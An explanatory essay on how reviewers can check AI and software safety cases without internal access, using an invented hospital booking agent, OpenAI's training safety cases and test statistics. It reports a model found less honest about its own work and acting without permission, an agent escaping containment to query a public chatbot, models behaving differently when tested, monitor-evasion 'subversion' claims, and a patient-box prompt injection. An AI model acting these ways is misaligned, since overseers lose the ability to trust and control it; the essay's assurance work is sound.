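# Checking a safety case without access to the system's internals

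## What a safety case is, and what its reviewer may be unable to see

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The supplier (the organisation that built the system) usually writes one before a high-stakes decision, such as starting up a reactor or releasing an AI model. A reviewer then decides whether to sign it. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence have worked this way for decades, and AI companies have recently begun to. The reviewer often cannot see the system's settings, data definitions, code or model weights (the learned numbers that determine a neural network's output), although the case depends on all of them.

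### Claim, argument and evidence

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into a claim about the system, evidence about its design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also takes in properties such as security.)

Take an invented hospital that wants to use an invented dose checker on its children's ward. A doctor orders a drug. The checker, which its supplier built around a language model, reads the order together with the child's record and warns the pharmacist if the dose looks too high. Cut down to four lines, the supplier's safety case might run:

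- Claim: on the children's ward, the checker misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 overdoses.
- Argument: the test orders resemble the ward's own, and the version tested is the version the ward will use, so the test result carries over.
- Evidence: a test on 5,000 orders with known overdoses, in which the checker missed none.
- Evidence: the supplier's list of settings and data fields for the version tested.

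Without the argument, the 5,000 results would prove little about the ward, since the orders might all have been for adults. Writers of safety cases do leave the argument out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published framework for AI that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim.

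The words "on the children's ward" set the scope of the case, so the hospital needs a new case if it moves the checker to intensive care. Even within that scope, a case does not prove its claim. Rushby calls these arguments inductive, meaning that good evidence makes the claim likely but does not guarantee it, and he adds that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong such an argument is.

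### From reactors to AI models

According to Rushby, British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 required them to. The idea spread after a government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. This argument gained force after an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 in 1988. The public inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%.

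Nobody ran the comparison that would show whether safety cases caused that fall. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before approval, but they found little empirical evidence of what the practice achieves. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, because their effects are hard to measure.

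Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design, with no explicit argument. In the late 1970s the UK considered an American reactor whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers working on its safety case realised they had no good way to fit a computer system into the narrative. So they required an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals.

Safety cases reached frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write them before major decisions such as deployment, and sketched one for a model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to show that the system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model would be unable to cause such harm even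 if it tried, because it stays below capability "red lines" drawn by experts. The evidence includes test reports, the findings of outside experts who attack the model to find weaknesses, and a forecast of how much more capable users could make it after release. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient.

The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. OpenAI was more guarded. In September 2026 it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among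 the processes the company had introduced.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, criticize AI safety cases for mostly justifying a finished model at the point of release. Aerospace engineers build a case from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They regard an aircraft as safe because of those decisions, with test flights as one step among many. The criticism seems fair, but meeting it would make the reviewer's position harder, because a case based on years of design decisions relies on records that only the supplier holds.

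### Who signs, and what a signature asserts

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages: the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator acts on it. One body sometimes fills the last two roles. Nuclear and rail regulators, for example, review cases themselves. For a defence system, the reviewer may be an independent safety assessor. In a hospital, it may be a clinical safety officer, a clinician who is responsible for the risks of the software used in care. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model's safeguards, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them.

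These reviewers do not all see the same evidence. A company's own committee can ask for almost any internal document, but it belongs to the organisation that wants to go ahead. An outside assessor is more independent but often sees only what the supplier chooses to show. Rushby's largest worry about safety cases is that a custom-made one gets few independent readers, and that readers who look for confirmation of its claims tend to find it.

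A reviewer who signs a safety case asserts that the argument holds and that the evidence is good enough for the stated use, not that the system will never fail. The reviewer should start from what Buhl and colleagues describe as the usual presumption, that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. A gap in the evidence therefore counts against the supplier. A clinical safety officer who signs for the dose checker is telling the ward's pharmacists that they may rely on it for children. If the officer has never seen the settings list in the fourth line of the case, the officer is taking the supplier's word for that part.

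### Configuration and schema

Two kinds of internal detail cause trouble out of proportion to their size. A system's configuration consists of the settings that shape its behaviour without changing its core code or model. In the dose checker these include:

- the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the language model receives before every order;
- the threshold at which the checker warns;
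- a filter that suppresses repeat warnings;
- a routing rule that sends simple orders to a smaller, cheaper model;
- permission to look up the child's blood tests.

The schema defines the data the system holds and exchanges. It specifies the tables and fields, each field's type and allowed values, and the format of any request to another tool. One line of the dose checker's schema might define "weight" as a number in kilograms that cannot be left blank.

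Suppose the safe limit for a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the limit for a 20-kilogram child is 300 milligrams. The hospital then updates its records software, and the new version fills the weight field in pounds, so the field for this child reads 44. The checker treats that as kilograms, calculates a limit of 660 milligrams, and lets an order for 600 pass without a warning, although it is twice the safe dose. Nobody has changed the checker's code or model, and all 5,000 test results are still true of the system that the supplier tested.

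A setting can cause the same failure. If the pharmacists complain of too many warnings and someone raises the threshold to "more than twice the limit", the order for 600 milligrams passes even when the weight is right.

Outside evaluators of AI models often lack this kind of information. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list deployment configurations among the facts that a developer may or may not disclose to evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits.

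### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for what a reviewer can see come from software testing and computer security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted them to AI and added the category of outside-the-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

| Access | What the reviewer gets | With the dose checker |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more | Enter made-up orders and note which ones bring up a warning |
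| Grey-box | Partial sight of the internals, such as output probabilities or selected logs | See also how close the model came to warning on each order |
| White-box | Full sight of code, weights and activations (the values a network computes on the way to an answer), and the ability to modify and rerun | Read the code and settings, run a copy, retrain the model and test it again |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the supplier made and runs the system: training data, documents, internal test results, staff | Read the reports of failed tests and question the engineers |

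The first three kinds of access can be ranked by strength. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes stronger access as bringing the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which is also roughly why suppliers refuse it. Outside-the-box access is not part of this ranking, because a reviewer may have extensive documents and no view of the internals, or a full copy of the weights and no information about the data used to train them.

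The boundaries between these categories are not quite settled. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box information, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts it with white-box access. The first choice makes some sense for a neural network, since much of the code was used to produce the weights. In ordinary software, the code is the system, so reading it is white-box access.

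The two papers also make claims about black-box access that sound opposed but can both be true. One says that any audit needs at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under review. The other says that it is too little for a rigorous audit. One limit is that a black-box tester cannot study a system's parts separately. If the dose checker refuses a dangerous request, the tester cannot tell whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it. This matters for configuration because an administrator can switch off a filter.

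The length of access also matters, and a month of modest access may be more useful than four days of extensive access. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access because evaluators may get anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

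### Withheld, or unreadable

Reviewers who complain that they cannot see inside a system may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

Even when the internals are readable, the supplier may withhold them. Some suppliers' reasons are real, and others are merely convenient. Charnock and colleagues describe a risk to trade secrets that arises well short of white-box access, because an analyst can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They also describe a security risk, since knowing how a safety filter works helps people get past it, and the burden on staff who would have to supervise the visitors. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential. The law can also prevent access, for instance when the training data contain patients' records.

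A company may publish a figure but withhold what outsiders need to verify it. OpenAI has released scores for how well its successive models predict text, and proposes such scores as one basis for industry-wide limits on capability. The released scores come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch.

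A supplier can give outsiders access to material it otherwise withholds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that would work with access to saved copies of its models, source code, training data and the engineers responsible. That access removes much of the first obstacle for those four. Everyone else, including any hospital that buys a product containing such a model, has to rely on what the four can publish.

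The other obstacle is that the internals may be available but impossible for anyone to understand by reading. The model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a trillion parameters, which are the weights and similar learned numbers. Reading one per second without stopping would take more than 31,000 years. The reader would still understand very little, because a single weight means almost nothing alone. No line among them sets the limit for a 20-kilogram child at 300 milligrams. The supplier has the same problem. OpenAI holds all of its own weights, yet it has published an essay with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

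White-box access still helps with a model of this kind. According to Casper and colleagues, it allows stronger automated attacks, retraining that can bring out dormant capabilities, and tools that trace some of the network's inner workings. But these are experiments on the weights, and they produce more evidence to weigh rather than letting a reviewer read the model as an engineer reads a wiring diagram.

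Conventional code falls somewhere between. A programmer can read any one line of it, but a large system has too many lines for one person to read, and Rushby notes that nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size. He suspects that human reasoning may also be unable to reliably assess safety cases themselves, which are typically huge.

Both suppliers and reviewers can make mistakes by confusing the two obstacles. A supplier may refuse to hand over a one-page list of settings on the ground that nobody understands neural networks anyway, and a reviewer who has received the weights may sign as though someone had understood them. A rough check is to ask whether the supplier's own engineers could answer the question by looking at the system. They could find the dose checker's warning threshold and the unit of its weight field in a few minutes, so if the clinical safety officer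 does not know these things, the supplier is withholding them and access would settle the matter. They could not tell from the model's weights alone how it will treat an oddly worded order, so access would not settle that question.

The officer still has to decide about the ward, probably with some of the settings missing and certainly without access to the model's internals. Which of the supplier's claims can the officer check, and how well? What may the officer then sign?

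## Sorting the claims by what must be seen to check them

The reviewer first breaks the safety case into separate claims, then asks what observation would show each one to be false and who could make that observation. Sometimes the reviewer can make it in an afternoon with a test account. For other claims, only the supplier can make it, and for a few, nobody can.

### Six claims about a booking agent

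In the same invented example, the hospital with the dose checker is also considering a booking agent, an AI system that arranges outpatient appointments. The agent reads referral letters and patients' messages, finds a slot and writes the booking into the hospital's records system. It also copies across whatever the clinic needs to know on the day, such as a latex allergy.

The supplier, which sells the agent to many hospitals, has given the clinical safety officer a safety case and a test account. It withholds the system prompts, the routing rules that decide which of several models handles a request, and the schema mapping, which matches each field in the hospital's records to a field in the agent's own. The safety case makes six claims:

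1. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the agent's writes to patient records is seriously wrong.
2. No rare input makes the agent behave differently.
3. Every site runs the version and configuration that the supplier tested.
4. The agent cannot write outside the appointments table.
5. The schema mapping carries every field correctly, including allergy codes.
6. The supplier's incident log is complete.

A "write" is any booking the agent creates, changes or deletes. Before anyone can test the error rate, the hospital and the supplier have to agree on what counts as "seriously wrong", such as a booking for the wrong patient or an urgent cancer referral booked as routine. The claim allows for a few such errors, so one doesn't refute it. The officer needs to count errors across many realistic requests, with a booking clerk deciding the right answer to each one beforehand. A test account is the right kind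 of access for this, although the number of requests may be a problem.

A single counterexample would refute the claim about rare inputs. Suppose the agent drops the urgent flag from any letter dated 29 February. The officer could discover this with the test account, but only if they thought to try such a letter. White-box access would allow a better search, but most inputs would still be untried. The supplier can't know that the claim is true either, so the officer should probably ask for a narrower one, for instance that the supplier tried a stated list of odd inputs and the agent handled them all correctly.

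The officer can do very little to check the claim that every site runs the tested version. Even within one hospital, the test account and the live service may have different settings. The supplier should have a record of what each site runs, and one mismatch would refute the claim. The officer would need access to those records and a way to confirm that they match the running systems, which engineers have separate methods for doing.

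The hospital can check, without access to the supplier's system, that the agent cannot write outside the appointments table. The agent logs in to the hospital's database through an account the hospital created, so the hospital's database administrator can look up what that account may change. If it may change only the appointments table, the database will reject any other change, whatever the prompts contain. A thousand test bookings that stayed inside the table would be weaker evidence, because the agent might still be able to write elsewhere. The administrator should also look for other ways into the database, such as a second account that the supplier's engineers use for remote repairs.

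To check the schema mapping, the officer can make up a patient with a latex allergy, request a booking and see whether the allergy arrives. But suppose the hospital's records have one code for "no known allergies" and another for "not yet asked", and the mapping turns both into "none". Every test with a real allergy would pass, but a patient nobody has asked would arrive at the clinic marked as having no allergies. The officer could catch this by testing every permitted value of every field, at least where the agent displays the result. Reading the mapping, which might run to only a few pages, would be quicker and would also cover the fields the agent doesn't display.

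Nobody can tell from an incident log whether it is complete, since a missing incident leaves no trace in it. The officer needs a second source, such as other hospitals' own lists of incidents, the supplier's support tickets, or the staff who answered the phone. One incident found through any of these but missing from the log would refute the claim.

| Claim | What would show it false | Who could see that | Least access needed |
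|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Error rate | More serious errors in a large, realistic test than the claimed rate allows | The hospital | Black-box |
| 2. Rare inputs | One input that changes the agent's behaviour | Anyone who thinks of trying it | Black-box to refute it; no access is enough to establish it |
| 3. Same version everywhere | One site with a different version or setting | The supplier | Outside-the-box: release records for all sites, checked against the running systems |
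| 4. Appointments table only | A permission to change some other table | The hospital's database administrator | None, because the hospital controls the database |
| 5. Schema mapping | One value that arrives changed | The supplier's engineers; the hospital in part | Grey-box: the mapping itself |
| 6. Complete log | One incident that the log lacks | Other customers and the supplier's staff | Outside-the-box: support records and interviews |

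With this table, the officer can ask the supplier for much less. None of the six claims requires the model weights, which the supplier would almost certainly refuse to hand over, though they would improve the search for rare inputs. The mapping and the release records are ordinary documents. The hospital's own error-rate test also depends on the release records because it uses the test account.

### Three levels of access

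A reviewer who knows what to ask for still has to negotiate, and AI companies and their outside evaluators have lacked common terms for what is on offer. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which combines a degree of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

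- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. They suggest it for a minor update to an existing model, or for a new model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release that brings a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It may suit a step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluators' results.

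The Code describes appropriate access in terms of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 correspond to these in that order. If they are right, AL1 and AL2 are feasible today. AL3 seems further off, at least where it depends on tools that let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it. They write that these tools must probably become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. They also expect the standards to change over time.

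The levels are meant for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the main worry is that evaluators will miss a dangerous ability. More access to the model helps with that, but it would help the hospital much less, because an evaluator with AL3 access to the booking agent's model could search hard for rare inputs and still know nothing about missing incidents. Evaluators can be given more information about a model without more access to it, so the hospital could reasonably ask for AL1 access with far more information than AL1 normally includes.

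### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The same sorting works on a real case, although an outsider can check less of it. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training its most capable models. They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express lists their three pillars as alignment training (teaching the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also mentions organisational measures: approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, along with provisions for dissent, audits and public disclosure. In November OpenAI described a wider process, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research systems to use by employees, and another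 before public release.

An outsider's main difficulty is timing. During training there is no product to buy, so outsiders lack even black-box access unless OpenAI grants it. For example, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn but dropped the release. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, internal tests found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and inclined to push ahead without asking permission. Customers might well have noticed both faults within weeks of a release, but without one, only OpenAI's staff and any testers it had invited could observe them.

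Outsiders can refute some claims in such a safety case but cannot confirm them. If OpenAI claims that models in training cannot reach the live internet, a single model that reaches it refutes the claim. In September an agent got through a gap in the company's restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The chatbot's operator presumably had a record of the query and could in principle have refuted the claim without OpenAI's help. But no outsider could have confirmed the claim in the months when it held, because an outsider who receives no such queries can't tell whether the containment is working or the queries are going elsewhere.

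Approvals are easier to check. The three leaders either signed before the training run or didn't, and OpenAI could show an outsider the record with little difficulty.

Incident disclosure raises the same problem as the hospital's log, and it also depends on what counts as an incident. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, thezvi connected the request with "tens of thousands of incidents". The two figures are probably counts of different things. In thezvi's view, an attempt by a model should count even if a safeguard stops it, and OpenAI's guidelines lack such a rule. Nobody can tell whether a log is complete until the supplier defines what an incident is.

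The guidelines also call for a complete account of the remaining risks, and thezvi is uneasy about the habit of listing risks one by one. I think the unease is justified, because

 a reviewer can refute such a list only by thinking of a risk that is missing from it. That takes imagination and expertise more than access.

In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess four narrower claims about "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. The agreement, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces it, gives Apollo's access for the first stage as a single list. Matched to the claims, the needs look roughly like this:

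| Claim | What would show it false | What someone must see | Could an outsider without an agreement check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A training task that rewarded it | Training data and records of interventions | No |
| Hard tests do not bring it out | One test that does | The models, including saved copies from training | Only on released models |
| Models have not tried it during internal use | One attempt | Records of employees' use | Only if an attempt affected someone outside |
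| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | A case that they miss | The monitoring systems and known test cases | No |

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about monitors. Apollo's list includes behaviours that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. If the monitors missed a case of a model subverting its instructions, that case would not be among those flagged. Apollo therefore needs to test the monitors before it can treat a short list of flags as good evidence that models rarely subvert their instructions.

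### A capability limit measured on private code

The industry-wide capability limits that OpenAI proposed in late November would add a new kind of claim to a safety case: that a model is still below the limit. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, bases the limits on perplexity, together with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which for a text of N tokens is:

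log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token), where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

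Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, adds that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

To check a reported score, someone would have to run the same model on the same text and average the results. That requires the probabilities for each token (grey-box access), the model as it was before later stages of training, and the text itself. Outsiders have none of these. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. If OpenAI published the code, later models might train on it and score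 well from memory. An assessor working inside OpenAI could rerun the measurement and investigate whether the shape of the published curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, a doubt that thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord.

Verifying a model's score would not establish that a model below the limit is safe enough. In the same post, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is presumably one reason he also wants other measurements.

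He also acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies because they train and test on different data. Microsoft's AI chief makes the same objection in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, which adds that Pachocki set no first limit or date. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until developers settle these points, no observation could refute a developer's claim to be below the limit.

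### True findings that mislead about the whole

A reviewer who breaks a safety case into claims may check each one correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the system. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means examining one part of a system, or a simplified version of it, and treating the result as enough to judge the whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and how a company governs itself, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

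At the hospital, the error could take at least four forms. One is portfolio blindness, in which the reviewer examines one of the supplier's products and overlooks the others. The booking agent may be confined to the appointments table, while the supplier's engineers repair faulty records at customers' sites with a different AI agent that the supplier has never sold. If that second agent can change any table, patients' records are still exposed even though the finding about the booking agent is true.

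Configuration drift makes a test report misleading over time. Suppose the supplier tested the agent with a setting that makes it ask a clerk before cancelling anything, and a busy clinic later has the setting turned off. The report is still accurate about the configuration the supplier tested, but the clinic no longer uses that configuration.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. For example, the agent might move an appointment by cancelling the old one and then booking a new one, which works in the supplier's tests. The hospital's software might sensibly close a referral whenever someone cancels its only appointment. When the agent moves an urgent patient's only appointment, the referral closes for a few seconds, and the urgent flag is gone by the time the agent makes the new booking. Neither the supplier nor the hospital would find a fault in its own software.

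Security boundaries are mismatched when two organisations each protect their own side but make different assumptions about what crosses between them. The supplier might trust everything in the hospital's records because only the hospital can send it, while the hospital lets patients type freely into a "reason for visit" box and treats the contents as harmless text. A patient could then type an instruction into the box, and the agent might follow it.

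The officer can look for the last two problems without more access to the supplier's internals. They can connect the test account to a copy of the hospital's records system, filled with made-up patients, instead of to the supplier's demonstration database.

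## How much testing from outside can prove

With only a test account, the clinical safety officer can test the supplier's claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the booking agent's writes to patient records are seriously wrong. The officer first has to decide how many test writes are enough and what to do if one goes wrong.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the agent only just fails to meet the claim, and gets a fraction p of its writes seriously wrong. Any one write is right with probability 1 − p, and n writes are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The officer wants an agent this bad to get through the test only rarely, with probability α at most. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

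n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

A worse agent would be even less likely to pass. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln α is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact figure is 29,956 writes without a serious error.

If the officer allows one error, the test must be longer, because a bad agent can now pass with either no errors or one. The condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ α, which takes about 47,400 writes to meet.

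| Claimed limit | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure | One clerk's time for the test with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 12 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4.7 million | 24 years |

The last column shows how long a booking clerk would need to judge the results at one minute each, working 40-hour weeks without holidays. A hospital could probably spare a clerk for 12 weeks to test a system it will use for years, but it won't spare one for 24 years.

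The officer has to choose between the two tests before starting. If they plan for a clean run but extend it to 47,400 writes after seeing one error, a bad agent's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

An agent that meets the claim can also easily fail the test. With a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, an agent has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 writes without an error. It would need a rate of about 1 in 584,000 to have a 95% chance. A single error in the test therefore leaves the claim unproven, but it's weak evidence that the claim is false.

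By this arithmetic, the supplier of the dose checker ran more than enough tests, since its claim of a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 required 2,995 and it tested 5,000 orders. Running 5,000 tests would provide little evidence about the booking agent, because an agent with an error rate at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would pass them all 61% of the time.

AI evaluators have begun to use the same calculation. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives it in reverse, for control policies that outsiders can only observe. After N runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 − α^(1/N), where α is 0.1 for 90% confidence, so about 45 clean runs support a limit of 5% at that confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar statistics to tests of harmful output. A model that produces nothing harmful on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public benchmark, has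 a harm rate below about 0.57% on prompts of that kind. Kaur compared the sizes of eight such test suites with the claims their users might want to make, and found them large enough for claims about common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for claims about rare, catastrophic ones.

### What the count takes for granted

The formula holds only if the tests follow the operational profile (the mix and frequency of inputs in real use), the trials are independent, someone judges every result correctly, and the system stays the same throughout. All four conditions are doubtful for an agent that takes many steps.

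Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The hospital could account for this by drawing its 30,000 test requests at random from last year's referral letters. That would make the letters realistic, but not the conditions the agent encounters after reading them. The agent searches for slots, reads what the records system returns and perhaps writes to the patient, and each step depends on the one before. A test calendar set up that morning won't contain a clinic that three other people are editing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests building test sets from past use or running a small trial release, which would help here. Some models may also behave differently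 when they recognise a test, and a realistic mix of letters doesn't rule that out.

Test results aren't independent when errors come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give two reasons for clustering: a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and a run of similar inputs can keep the system in the region where it fails. If the booking agent misreads a clinic's calendar, it may misplace every appointment there until someone notices. Suppose the 30,000 tests cover 300 clinics with 100 bookings each and, as an extreme case, that a clinic's bookings either all go right or all go wrong. The officer then has only 300 independent results, which support a limit of 1 in 100.

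Salako and Zhao found situations in which the simple formula, which assumes independence, was still conservative despite clustering. They also found situations in which a run with a few failures gave more confidence than a perfect one. This can happen because a perfect run may only mean that the test results were strongly correlated, and scattered failures make that less likely.

The judge may be wrong too. If the booking clerk notices only four in five serious errors, the officer needs about 37,400 clean results rather than 29,956, and nobody knows the true fraction. Judging is especially hard when the system's action changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If no accident follows, that doesn't show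 the braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Their statistical method assumes such judgments are correct. A clerk who looks only at the final calendar will miss an urgent flag that was lost when the booking agent moved an appointment. The supplier's claim is about writes, so the clerk has to check each one.

An ordinary program stays the same until someone installs a new version. An agent may keep notes on earlier conversations, so after 10,000 bookings it is not quite the same agent that made the first one. The supplier may also replace the model behind it at any time. Strictly, the officer must restart the count from zero after each such change, but can't do so without knowing about the change.

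When a dangerous task has several steps, how much an agent's failures in testing prove depends on whether it would keep its progress after a failed attempt. To find out whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, for example, evaluators often divide the attack into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and give it a few tries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what evaluators can claim if the agent fails every try. With four milestones and ten failed tries at each, they can claim at 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, if every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts.

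The difference comes from how the risk grows with the number of attempts. Let p be a small probability of passing any one milestone and B the number of attempts. An agent that must pass all four in a row has a probability of about B × p^4 of finishing. If it can pass them one at a time, the probability is about (Bp)^4 / 24, so doubling the attempts makes success about 16 times as likely. An agent that saves files as it works is closer to the second situation, and its evaluators should say which one they assumed. They should also say why they believe the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared states. The result from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues depends on that assumption, which the tests don't check.

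### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

A civil airliner's critical systems should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defend this target as reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they argue that nobody can show by testing that a program meets the target.

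Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and the reviewer has no other grounds for an opinion about it. On one analysis, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). So the reviewer can give even odds that it will run for another T hours without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the reviewer would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

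A reviewer who has other reasons for confidence can start with a more favourable belief, but testing then adds very little. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has completed 1,000 hours of testing and needs even odds of surviving a million hours. In the cases they work through, the reviewer can conclude that it meets this requirement only by giving it nearly even odds of doing so before the test begins.

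NASA's Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long a tester would wait to see one failure. Their example is a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. One copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would shorten the wait to 114,155 years, and testing 10,000 would shorten it to 114 years. They add that the cost of equipment rarely allows more than ten copies.

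These figures are for software that runs continuously, several times a second. Butler and Finelli also calculate the testing time for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system has one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. The booking agent is closer to this case because it waits for requests. Its supplier can also run a thousand copies at once for far less than the price of a thousand flight computers, and may well be able to afford three million test bookings. But someone has to judge the result of each one, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often makes testing slower than real operation.

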